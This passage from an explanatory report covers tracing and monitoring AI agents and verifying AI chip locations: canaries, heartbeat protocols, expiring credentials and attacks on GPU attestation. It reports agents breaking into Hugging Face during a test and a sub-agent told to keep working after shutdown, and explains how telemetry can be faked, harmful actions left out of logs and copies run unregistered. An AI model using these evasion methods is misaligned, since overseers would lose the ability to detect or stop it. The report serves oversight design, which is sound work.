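Canaries carried by meaning survive rephrasing better. With five traits, general rephrasing reduced detection only slightly for web pages and the cyber agent, and from 96.4% to 83.1% for conversations. When the operator knew the full list of possible traits, detection fell to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for the cyber agent and 19.2% for conversations. A web page repeats its purpose in many places, while a short chat message may show a trait only once.

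This kind of rewriting also removes information the agent needs. In a chat test with nine traits, it cut 28% of the names and similar details from the messages, and 27% of the numbers. A scammer's agent that loses the name of the victim's bank or the agreed sum may fail. But the test didn't measure how many scams would fail as a result, so it is hard to say how many operators would accept the missing details.

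### Contact, cooperation and a hosted model

Canaries can trace an agent only if someone can show it text or knows exactly what it has already read. If an agent does its damage in one visit and the victim kept no record of what the agent read, investigators have nothing to search for.

The vendor also has to keep logs of what its models read, link them to accounts and agree to search them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, and the agents were running in an internal test, so a search limited to customers' accounts would have missed them. Hugging Face also didn't know which model the agents used, so an authority would have had to send its request to every vendor that might have hosted it.

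A match leads to an account, which may not lead directly to a person. The account holder may have given a false name, or a thief may be using the holder's key. Some companies, such as the voice-agent platform Vapi, let customers build agents on other vendors' models. If the platform pays for the model calls, the vendor's log will lead to the platform, and the authority will have to ask the platform as well.

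The most serious limit is that the method works only when a vendor hosts the model. An operator who runs a model on their own machines sends nothing to a vendor, so no outside log contains the canary. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method. They argue that even capable attackers depend on hosted models, and cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. But vendors can report only the attacks that pass through their own systems, so such cases don't show how many attackers host their own models.

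Self-hosting is practical for some security work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own servers to analyse the July attack after commercial vendors' safety filters blocked its requests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those that carried out the intrusion. If so, attackers will have less reason to use a vendor's service that logs their activity.

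A failed search doesn't prove that an operator is self-hosting. The agent may never have read the canary, its software may have removed it, or the right vendor may have refused to search.

### Why this is still identification on contact

This method is a form of identification on inspection, because tracing begins only when someone who has encountered the agent asks a vendor to search its logs. The vendor's account records then serve as a registry, much as they would if the agent had presented a signed identifier. Vendors log model calls continuously, but an agent makes those calls to get answers, not to report that it is running. It may make a hundred calls in an hour and none the next day, and nobody treats the gap as a warning.

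The logs allow the check to be done after the agent has gone, whereas an inspector in a warehouse can't check chips that have already left. How long the check remains possible depends on when the vendor deletes its logs. If it deletes them after 30 days, a victim who reports the agent on day 31 is too late.

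## Having agents report that they are running

An agent can show that it is still running by sending a heartbeat, a short message that goes out at a fixed interval even when the agent has no work. A monitor on another machine raises an alarm if a heartbeat doesn't arrive on time.

An agent can report some problems itself, such as running out of budget or losing access to a tool. It can't report a crash, because the code that would send the message has also stopped, or a lost connection, because the message can't be sent. For these failures, something else that is still working has to raise the alarm.

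But a computer that hears nothing from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is merely slow, as Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) point out in *Which $\Diamond \mathcal{P}$ Algorithm is Suitable for You?*. A monitor can only set a deadline, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### A working website with a silent agent

*Muslim* (Elnawasany, 2026) describes MUSLIM, an Arabic voice assistant that answers questions about Islam from cited texts. Its website runs on commercial hosting, while the agent runs on a single machine that the developer controls. If that machine stops, the website still loads normally but nobody can talk to the assistant, so a monitor that checked only the website would not detect the failure.

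The agent's machine therefore sends heartbeats to a separate monitor that depends on neither the machine nor the website. When the latest heartbeat is too old, the monitor reports an outage. A public status page shows the agent as healthy, degraded or down. "Degraded" covers an agent that is running but hasn't connected to the service that carries the audio, so users can't reach it. Elnawasany gives no figures for how often the agent went silent or how quickly the monitor detected it.

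The monitor should be separate because alarms can fail along with the system they monitor. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied 22 silent failures in another personal-assistant system. During one nine-hour outage, three alarms failed independently. A quiet-hours setting suppressed one, another wrote a warning to a log without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking. In a different incident, the monitoring program itself crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Wu now has an independent job check the monitor's heartbeat, and sends alerts by a route that the failing component can't take down.

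### The Agent Status Protocol

Most monitoring tools have their own way of describing an agent's condition. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common one. Their October 2026 draft is version 0.1, which they offer for discussion, and it contains no measurements. Agents send short messages to a status server that the operator runs, and dashboards or other programs read the results from the server. The basic procedure is:

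1. Registration. The agent sends its identifier, name and heartbeat interval, which must be between 1 and 300 seconds. The server rejects other messages from an agent that hasn't registered.
2. Heartbeats. The agent sends at least one per interval. Any other message from the agent also counts, but a message about the agent from another program doesn't.
3. Missed deadline. If nothing arrives for 2.5 intervals, the server marks the agent "unreachable" and notifies anyone watching. It should keep the agent's last known task on display, marked as out of date.
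4. Return. The agent's next message restores its normal status. After a long silence, for which the draft recommends 24 hours, the server may drop the agent from its live list.
5. Shutdown. An agent that stops on purpose deregisters first, so a planned stop doesn't cause an alarm.

A hung agent can pass this check if a separate part of its program keeps sending heartbeats. ASP therefore recommends sending them from the agent's main work loop and including a counter that rises whenever the agent finishes a step, such as a model call or a tool call. The agent can declare how long the counter may go without rising. If the counter exceeds that limit while the agent has a task in progress, the server marks the agent "stalled". A task waiting for a person's approval doesn't count as in progress.

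The counter would catch a hang but probably not a loop, because an agent that repeats the same tool call forever keeps finishing steps. To catch loops, the agent can declare a maximum duration when it starts a task, and the server can mark the task as timed out if it runs longer.

Other programs can also report on an agent, including guardrails, which screen what an agent does or produces. A guardrail can place an agent in quarantine, and the agent can't clear that status by reporting that all is well. An operator's decision outranks a guardrail's, so a guardrail can't release an agent that an operator has quarantined.

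This ranking doesn't apply to complaints from other agents. If one agent reports that its calls to another keep timing out, the server shows the complaint beside the second agent's own report of good health and leaves someone else to decide which is right. That seems sensible, since a faulty or malicious agent could otherwise get healthy ones marked as broken.

### Detection time and false alarms

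With a 30-second interval, the server's deadline falls 75 seconds after the last heartbeat. If the agent crashes $u$ seconds after that heartbeat, the alarm comes $75-u$ seconds after the crash. Since $u$ can be anything from 0 to 30, detection takes between 45 and 75 seconds, or 60 seconds on average. For any interval $h$, the average is

$$2.5h - \frac{h}{2} = 2h.$$

A shorter interval reveals crashes sooner but creates more opportunities for false alarms. One lost heartbeat does no harm, but two in a row leave a gap of three intervals, which is past the deadline. If the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability $p$, the expected number of false alarms per agent per day is

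$$\frac{86{,}400}{h}\,(1-p)\,p^2.$$

The last column of the table assumes that $p$ is 1%.

| Heartbeat interval | Time from crash to alarm | Average | False alarms per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 8.6 |
| 10 seconds | 15 to 25 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.86 |
| 30 seconds | 45 to 75 seconds | 1 minute | 0.29 |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 to 12.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.03 |

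Real losses cluster, so these figures are only approximate. ASP sends its messages over ordinary web connections, which resend lost packets, and most long gaps will come from outages or overloaded machines.

Wang and colleagues measured such gaps between four computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium, and used them to compare 13 ways of judging when a heartbeat is late. The computers weren't running AI agents, and they sent 10 or 100 heartbeats a second, far more than an agent would. Allowing two seconds for detection instead of 0.2 cut the lowest achievable rate of false alarms about 100-fold with 100 heartbeats a second, and more than 200-fold with 10. Once the monitor could wait half a second, sending 100 heartbeats a second was slightly worse than sending 10.

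One of the computers sent no messages for 219.7 seconds while it was still running. A server that required a heartbeat every 30 seconds would have listed it as unreachable for more than two minutes.

AI agents add their own delays because models can be slow to answer. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a blockchain network in which agents call one another, says the slowest 1% of medium-length model calls take 5 to 20 seconds or more. It warns that a 3-second heartbeat would make normal calls look like crashes. Its solution is a sidecar, a small helper program that answers heartbeats within milliseconds while the model is still working.

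If an agent sends heartbeats from its main loop every 30 seconds and the loop waits for the model, a call of more than 45 seconds can trigger a false alarm, and one of more than 75 seconds always will. A sidecar prevents these false alarms, but its heartbeat shows only that the sidecar is running. A reasonable compromise is to have a helper such as a sidecar send the heartbeats, include the progress counter in them, and allow more time without progress than without a heartbeat before raising an alarm.

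### Liveness, state and actions

Operators use three kinds of report, which answer different questions.

| Report | Question it answers | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | Is the agent still running and connected? | A heartbeat | Whether it is doing anything useful |
| State | What condition is it in, and what is it waiting for? | "Awaiting approval" or "rate-limited" | Whether the agent's account is true |
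| Record of actions | What did it do, and when? | A trace or a log of tool calls | Whether it is still running |

Many developers record their agents' actions with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data from software. A trace consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call. The software exports a span only when the operation ends, so an agent that hangs halfway through a tool call may leave no span for that call. Many systems also keep only a sample of their spans. As Gosmar and colleagues point out, a missing span could mean that nothing happened, that the system discarded the span or that the agent died. Traces are therefore good for reconstructing an incident but unreliable for detecting that an agent has stopped.

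A heartbeat can't replace the record of actions either. Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, describes a system that sends heartbeats from each machine running agents but tracks every task separately. Hong notes that a heartbeat shows only that the machine reported recently. To judge an action, an operator needs to know who authorised it and, where possible, needs a receipt from the service that carried it out. The receipt is better evidence than the agent's own log because the agent didn't write it.

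One of Wu's incidents shows that an agent can run normally and still be useless. The agent happened to save some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name that had a special meaning in the surrounding software. The software then instructed the model to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention, and removed the code before sending the reply. Users received nothing for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

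In another incident, a bug put error messages into the material for a daily digest. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as usual. In about 70% of the silent failures that Wu studied, a person discovered the problem by reading the output. That share partly reflects how Wu chose the cases, since a failure that an automatic test caught at once wouldn't have counted as silent.

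### How well telemetry catches failures

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measured how many failures a monitor could catch from telemetry alone. The study used 2,823 recorded agent runs, many with deliberately introduced faults. The monitor learned what healthy runs looked like from the text of each step, the model's uncertainty and details of its tool calls. It raised an alarm when a run departed from that pattern.

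Its success depended on the kind of failure. The ranges below cover different sets of runs with real tools.

| Failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same steps | 48–100% |
| A chain of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor detected changes in what the agent did better than it detected errors in the information the agent used. Adding measurements of the content helped, but the monitor still could not detect a wrong number that looked plausible without something to compare it with.

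Simple rules did better than the monitor in a direct comparison. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs. A program that recalculated the agent's final total from its tool results caught 60% of failures, and 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required call. Neither version raised false alarms. Dubey had written these rules after looking at failures in the same runs, so a later test on 120 new runs is fairer. In that test, the two versions caught 54% and 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The rules only work on tasks with a checkable answer, which many tasks don't have.

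The monitor also had to be recalibrated for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated it on one small model and used it on another, it did no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. An operator who kept switching models, as crabby-rathbun's operator did, would have trouble using it.

These results apply more to accidents than to attacks. The test closest to a hijacking used a public collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. The monitor flagged 31% of the unsafe runs, and 51% of those in which the agent used more privileges than it should have. The study's agents ran on small or older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of how well heartbeats catch failures in AI agents.

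Other agents can supply some of the missing judgement. In *MeshHeal* (2026), agents score one another's work, and the system looks for an agent whose scores stay unusually low. It averages the last eight shortfalls because a single poor answer may be due to chance.

### Credentials that expire without a heartbeat

An alarm achieves nothing if nobody responds to it. Operators can give agents credentials that expire unless something keeps renewing them, so that there is an automatic consequence when an agent stops reporting.

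*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to supercomputers. Each machine sends signed heartbeats that include its security status. A clean report renews the machine's lease, a time-limited permission to work, while a report of a problem leads to the machine's removal. If a machine stops reporting, its lease expires. The lease lasts long enough that a working machine doesn't lose access between renewals.

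Expiry also stops an agent from resuming work with old instructions. In *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, an agent that returns with an expired lease must update its information and request a new lease before it can control anything.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, sends heartbeats in the other direction, from an agent to the sub-agents it has created. This addresses a different risk, which is that sub-agents keep working after an operator has shut down the agent in charge. The scheme has three steps:

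1. The parent agent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. A sub-agent that wants to use a tool attaches a recent heartbeat to its signed request.
3. The tool's server checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old.

The server needs only the parent's public key and a clock to make this check, so it can do so even if it has lost contact with everyone else. After the parent stops, its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds, plus any clock error.

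Deochake tested a faster version, with a limit of 20 seconds, on five sub-agents running GPT-4o-mini. After their parent stopped, they made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds before stopping. With ordinary OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for almost another hour. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired.

A false alarm does more harm under such a scheme because it stops a working agent, perhaps halfway through a payment. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, servers wrongly refused 1.11% of requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old. Raising the limit to 30 seconds cut the rate to 0.15%, but gave sub-agents 20 more seconds of access after a shutdown.

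*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have used its credential to create other credentials or start a long-running job, which can continue after the original credential expires. An operator has to find and revoke those credentials and stop those jobs separately.

An agent's identity record should last longer than its permissions, so that investigators can still find out whose agent it was after its credentials expire. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours a permanent identity record combined with short-lived, narrow permissions.

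### A hijacked agent

A hijacked agent can send every heartbeat on time, increase its progress counter and report itself healthy. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a liveness check alone can't expose such an agent. The same problem applies to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which weren't hijacked but were running and making progress during the attack.

ASP relies on something else, such as a guardrail or a person reading the record of actions, to notice the bad behaviour. ASP then makes the finding visible to every program that reads the status server and stops the agent from clearing it. Quarantine is only a status, so other software has to withhold work from the agent or block its requests.

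The operator can also revoke the credential that the agent uses to report. The server will then reject the agent's heartbeats and mark it unreachable, but the agent may still be running, with access to email or a payment system. The operator needs to revoke that access too.

Renewable credentials help once someone has detected the hijacking. Deochake gave a sub-agent a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working after its parent had stopped. With only a guardrail in place, the sub-agent made 20 successful tool calls. With expiring credentials, it still followed the instruction, but the server refused all 10 of its attempts.

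### An unregistered copy

Heartbeats are even less useful against an agent that nobody registered. The status server isn't monitoring for that agent's heartbeats, so their absence doesn't trigger an alarm. ASP requires agents to register before sending other messages, but this affects only agents that try to report.

If the original crashes but a copy with its reporting credential keeps sending heartbeats in its name, the server will still show the original as running. The message counters might reveal the copy, since two programs numbering their messages separately would probably get out of sequence, but the draft doesn't require the server to raise an alarm about this.

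Restricting access works better than waiting for reports. If every tool requires a current lease, a copy without one can't use those tools. A copy with stolen credentials can still use them for as long as it also has fresh heartbeats. In Deochake's test, a thief with a sub-agent's key and a stored heartbeat had the same access as the real sub-agent, and both lost it 13.2 seconds after the parent's shutdown.

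A registry can also limit which agents a copy can work with. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a registry on Amazon's cloud in which agents looking for help can find only agents that have passed an evaluation. An unregistered copy wouldn't appear in the search results, but it could still visit websites or send messages.

To find copies, operators have to compare the registry with what is running. Wu's system began doing this for scheduled jobs after a listed job turned out never to have started. The same method could reveal an unlisted program if it is running on the operator's own machines. If a thief runs a copy elsewhere but uses the operator's model account, the extra calls will appear in the vendor's log and on the operator's bill. The copy will appear in neither the log nor the bill if the thief also supplies the model.

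## Testing each method against tampering

A smuggler or a thief will attack the weakest part of a scheme, which may not be the part its designers worked hardest on. Four questions help to find it:

1. What does the adversary already hold? It could be the chip, the server around it, a copied key or control of the network.
2. What do they have to forge?
3. Is one forgery enough, or do they have to keep it up?
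4. What trace does a failed attempt leave?

The answers also depend on how much the adversary fears being caught. IAPS and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) use the same three levels. Minimally adversarial owners spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery. Covertly adversarial owners will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial owners, such as a hostile state, don't mind being discovered, so a trace deters only the first two groups.

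The person suspected of tampering with a chip is usually its owner, who may have years alone with the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much past work on chip security aimed instead to protect users from other people.

### From a fused key to a signed report

An inspector's laptop and a landmark server both rely on the same signature from the GPU. Nvidia has published little about how the GPU produces it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the process for the H100 by intercepting messages between the GPU and its software and comparing them with Nvidia's patents:

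1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses. Only a security processor inside the GPU appears to have access to it.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. Two further certificates link it to a root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself.
3. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key pair, the attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for this new key.
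4. The verifier checks all five certificates and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
5. The GPU signs its report with the attestation key. The report has 64 records of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with a signed list of approved values.

The report also includes the verifier's nonce, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains.

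Because the attestation key depends on the firmware, a firmware update should make a stolen attestation key useless once verifiers reject the old version, but an update can't replace a stolen fused key. Anyone who controlled Nvidia's signing keys, at the top of the chain, could also certify a chip that doesn't exist.

The GPU's report doesn't cover the server around it. Nvidia's confidential computing, which encrypts data so that the server's owner can't read or alter it during use, needs a CPU with similar protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which a remote verifier checks both the GPU's report and a signed statement from an Intel CPU. The result therefore depends on both Nvidia's and Intel's keys.

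### What researchers have broken

Recent studies have found weaknesses in different parts of this arrangement. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attacks the CPU, while Gu and colleagues studied the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes MOLE, an attack on the firmware of a different family of GPUs.

| Work | Hardware | Access needed | What the attacker gains |
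|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Recent Intel and AMD server CPUs | Physical access and control of the operating system | Secret keys, including Intel keys that can sign false attestations |
| Gu and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | Control of the host server | A view of some command traffic, and possibly the power to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| MOLE, as described by Hasan | Arm Mali GPUs | Control of the operating system | Malicious firmware that can leak data and change an AI model's results |

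Chuang and colleagues read the traffic between a CPU and its memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's service still rated as fully trusted and up to date, and could use it to sign false statements about what a machine was running. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as a three-minute attack.

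The same post says the attack defeats protections from all three chipmakers, though Nvidia's failed indirectly. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, without extracting a key from a GPU. They then ran AI work with no protection while still passing the check.

The manufacturers don't promise to stop these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three generations of affected server processors and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same position, and that Intel says it can't fix the memory encryption in existing CPUs with an update. Nvidia had already said in an August 2025 white paper, cited by Tee and Happel, that its confidential computing isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks.

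That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts to keep them physically secure, but much less so for export controls, where the smuggler may control access to the building.

The H100 findings are less serious for tracing because none of the weaknesses gave the researchers the GPU's identity key. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU encrypted the contents of commands but left most of the accompanying control information readable. They also scanned the GPU's control registers and found 1,042 fields that still returned values to the host in protected mode. They couldn't tell whether those fields were harmless, because Nvidia doesn't document them. They reported their findings to Nvidia's security team.

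MOLE shows what can happen when one check in the chain is missing. The Mali GPUs load firmware from the host without checking a signature, whereas the H100 checks Nvidia's signature first. Hasan proposes adding such a check and measured an average delay of 1.34 milliseconds, though only in a software emulation of the hardware.

Nobody in these studies extracted a fused key from a data-centre GPU. Tee and Happel think someone could extract one with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams, but the demonstrations they cite were on other hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks.

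Tee and Happel's fingerprinting method has no key to steal, so an adversary would instead try to predict the GPU's response or make the GPU finish its 2.9-second test sooner. Finishing 10% sooner would save 290 milliseconds, enough to hide a move to anywhere on Earth at the speed of light in fibre. Tee and Happel also haven't established that the fingerprint stays the same after transport or at different temperatures.

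### Cheating an inspector and cheating a landmark server

A stolen GPU key would undermine both methods, but they have different weaknesses while the key is safe.

| | Inspection | Timed reporting |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary holds | The building, the servers and usually some notice | The chip, its server and its network connection |
| What they must forge | The right chips in the right place during the visit | A signed answer that arrives quickly enough |
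| Once or continually? | Once per visit | At every check |
| Trace of a failed attempt | Fake equipment, altered labels, witnesses | A wrong signature, a late answer or silence |

Inspectors collect physical evidence, and a failed attempt to deceive them can leave a lot of it. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors have the alleged dummy servers and camera footage of people relabelling them. An inspector can also open a server and follow a cable, which would reveal a link to a GPU elsewhere.

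The weakness of inspection is that an owner with notice can bring chips back for the visit and move them again afterwards. Inspectors may also look only where the owner has told them to. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which international inspectors missed in the late 1980s partly because they relied on routine inspections of particular facilities. The inspectorate later began to use a wider range of information about each country.

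Reporting gives the owner no such break. If each daily check has a 1% chance of exposing a deception and the checks are independent, the deception has a 37% chance of lasting 100 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. But the checks may not be independent, because a trick that works one day will probably work the next. Frequent checks help most when something changes between them, such as which landmark server sends the request or which route the message takes.

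#### Attacks on the timing

Delaying a chip's answers can't reduce the upper limit on its distance, but it can shift the result if a system estimates the chip's location instead. IAPS cites experiments in which added delays moved the estimated location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Rejecting answers that arrive after a fixed cut-off time prevents this.

Faster answers are more worrying. An owner could rent dark fibre, which is unused optical cable, to avoid the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a private line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Calibrating the distance limit to ordinary internet traffic makes the circles smaller but easier to cheat, because the calibration assumes some delay that a private line can avoid. Such a line can't beat a limit based on the speed of light in fibre.

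#### Attacks on the landmark servers

An adversary who controls a landmark server can report false times. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted a location estimate by about 700 km. O'Gara and colleagues add that attackers could disable landmarks by flooding them with traffic, or interfere with their calibration, perhaps with help from an internet provider.

They recommend many well-protected landmarks and repeated measurements, and cite a method that tolerates some compromised servers. Landmarks inside or near a restricted country give more precise results, but that country's agents can reach them more easily.

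#### Attacks on the host

If the server's software answers for the GPU, an owner could have a machine near the landmark send the timed reply and get the GPU's signature separately, without breaking any encryption. The landmark therefore has to keep timing until the GPU's signed nonce arrives.

The TEE.fail result gives an attacker little help if the GPU signs every timed answer, because an attestation borrowed from a distant GPU still has to travel from that GPU, which adds delay. A scheme that relies on the CPU to identify the source of the answer lacks this protection.

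After the TEE.fail disclosure, according to Chuang and colleagues, some services began checking that their hardware was in a secure cloud facility. Those services use location to support attestation, so the reasoning becomes circular when chip tracing uses attestation to support location. If the owner is a suspect, somebody needs independent evidence of the chip's location, such as from a visit.

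A stolen GPU key would remove the main advantage of reporting. The thief could put the key on an ordinary machine near the landmark, which could answer every day while the chip worked elsewhere. The thief would then need only one theft instead of a year of continual deception, at least until the verifier revoked the key. Each registered chip has a separate key to steal, so the cost of later extractions matters more than the cost of the first. An inspector who asked to see the chip would still find it missing.

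An owner can also send no report at all. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host can cut off the GPU at will. For a smuggler, blaming the silence on a plausible fault may be safer than sending a false report that could be detected.

### Stolen keys and false telemetry for agents

A thief who copies an agent's signing key can produce genuine signatures, so they don't have to forge anything else. The key works until it expires or the operator revokes it. The theft may leave no trace outside the operator's machine, but each site can record the signatures it accepts.

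Someone who falsifies telemetry has to keep the false reports consistent. A heartbeat is easy to fake, since a short script can send one every 30 seconds. A false record of actions is harder to maintain because it has to agree with other people's records. O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to hide AI work on chips, including tampering with the measurements, adding pointless computation and spreading the work across several providers. An agent's operator could likewise invent harmless tool calls, leave out harmful ones or divide a task among several accounts.

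#### Keys held in hardware

An operator can keep the signing key in a separate security chip that signs requests but never releases the key. This protects the key from being copied, so an intruder can use it only while they have access to the agent's machine. During that time, the chip will sign whatever the compromised software gives it.

Confidential computing goes further by letting a verifier check which software is running, a process called attestation. This could expose a modified agent or a false telemetry program, but a dishonest operator may own the hardware and be able to tamper with it. Using the access a hardware owner has, Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of two applications, including a front end for a language model. Both still passed attestation while running outside the protected environment.

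#### Short lifetimes and revocation

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment and can't renew it, the copy will work for half the credential's lifetime on average. That is 12 hours for a credential that lasts a day and 15 seconds for one that lasts 30 seconds. Short lifetimes therefore help even if nobody notices the theft, unless the thief has also stolen the key that renews the credential.

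Revocation can stop that thief, but only after somebody notices the theft and every site learns of the revocation. Neither remedy does much against false telemetry, because an operator who lies about an agent can renew its credentials on time and has no reason to revoke them.

#### Outside observers

False telemetry is easier to catch when someone else has a record of the same events. For example, a bank keeps its own record of a payment, and a model vendor logs the agent's calls. The Agent Status Protocol applies a similar idea by preventing an agent from overruling a guardrail's report about that agent.

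Suppose outside records cover a random 10% of an agent's actions, and the operator leaves 20 actions out of the log. The chance that at least one omission conflicts with an outside record is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

This assumes that someone compares the records and that the operator can't tell which actions others have recorded. A careful operator who could tell would choose the unrecorded ones. Comparing records can also reveal a stolen key, for instance if a site receives signed requests that don't appear in the honest operator's own log.

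For an agent that handles money, a good minimum is a hardware-held key, credentials that expire within minutes, and receipts from the services it uses. The receipts matter most if the operator is the suspect, because the operator controls everything else.

### Is a scheme worth having if people can evade it?

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure, international cooperation and intensive checking. The article also questions whether a chip's location would show who uses or controls it. A GPU at the same coordinates in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

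IAPS accepts that sophisticated adversaries could evade its method but compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. Smugglers may make mistakes, and even those who don't care about discovery have to spend money on the deception and keep it working. Avellar and Grunewald also think raising the cost of evasion is enough. CSET is more cautious because it thinks the shortcomings limit the net benefit.

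The cost argument depends on the kind of cost. Suppose a smuggler expects to gain $g$ on each of $N$ chips. Evasion costs $c$ per chip plus a fixed amount $F$, and there is a probability $p$ of a penalty worth $L$. The scheme deters a smuggler who is guided by money if

$$c + \frac{F+pL}{N} > g.$$

A private line at IAPS's highest price would cost about $1.4 million a year, or $14,000 per chip for a smuggler with 100 chips and about $175 per chip for one with 8,000. That might ruin the smaller smuggler. It would be a minor expense in a deal like the one AI Frontiers cites from Bloomberg, which sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, or roughly $37,500 each, to Russia. Fixed costs therefore mainly stop small smugglers, while costs that rise with every chip, such as extracting each key, affect large ones too.

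Cost estimates can also go out of date quickly. TEE.fail cut the apparent price of one kind of attack by more than 99%, using equipment already on sale.

The supporters are right if authorities use a scheme to decide whom to investigate. A smuggler who passes the check is no better hidden than before, and one who fails gives investigators a lead. But if a pass makes authorities less suspicious, they might cancel an inspection or approve a larger sale because a chip had passed its checks for a year. A smuggler who cheated successfully would then be better off than with no scheme.

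O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could reduce the need for wider export controls, but say governments might need extremely high confidence before removing existing ones. A method good enough to generate leads may not be good enough to justify selling chips to a riskier customer. The objection about the GPU in Singapore applies in both cases, because even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip.

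#### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful technical evidence would be a test in which independent attackers own the chips and try to make them appear to be somewhere else. The testers would need to report how often the attackers succeeded, how long each deception lasted and what it cost per chip. The case for remote checks would be much stronger if well-funded attackers failed for months, and much weaker if anyone found a cheap, repeatable way to extract keys from data-centre GPUs.

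To learn how smugglers behave, which such a test wouldn't show, BIS could require timed reporting for a randomly chosen half of comparable shipments and later inspect both halves by surprise. If timed reporting cut diversion from 10% to 5%, about 430 shipments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Inspectors would need to collect signed answers and check that the chips are the ones on the sales record, or they might mistake dummies for the chips that were sold.

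BIS would also need to record how many alarms were confirmed as diversions and how many had innocent causes. If diversion stayed the same and most alarms were false, the sceptics would have the better argument, even if nobody had broken the encryption.

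## Working out cost, power and staff

A network of landmark servers costs about the same whether it checks ten thousand chips or a million, while inspectors have to make another trip for each additional data centre. Which method is cheaper therefore depends mainly on the number of chips and how often they are checked.

### Published estimates for reporting

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for delay-based verification would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the server figure comes from an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year.

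In 2024, IAPS estimated that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed a few dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these numbers extremely tentative. At those prices, 36 servers would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years. The later estimate has about three to fourteen times as many servers, and each costs roughly four times the highest yearly figure from 2024.

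The number of servers depends on what the verifier wants to know. A few dozen may be enough to rule out China for most chips. Locating a chip to within about 100 km takes many more. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites studies that used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". Its full report gives a range of 39 to 500 servers, according to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from the Washington think tank R Street Institute. At $25,000 each, 39 servers would cost just under $1 million a year. CSET also compared ways for chips to sign their answers, and found that ordinary software is the cheapest but least secure, while new hardware is the most secure but can't cover chips already sold. It recommends signing in firmware as a compromise.

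### What a visit might cost

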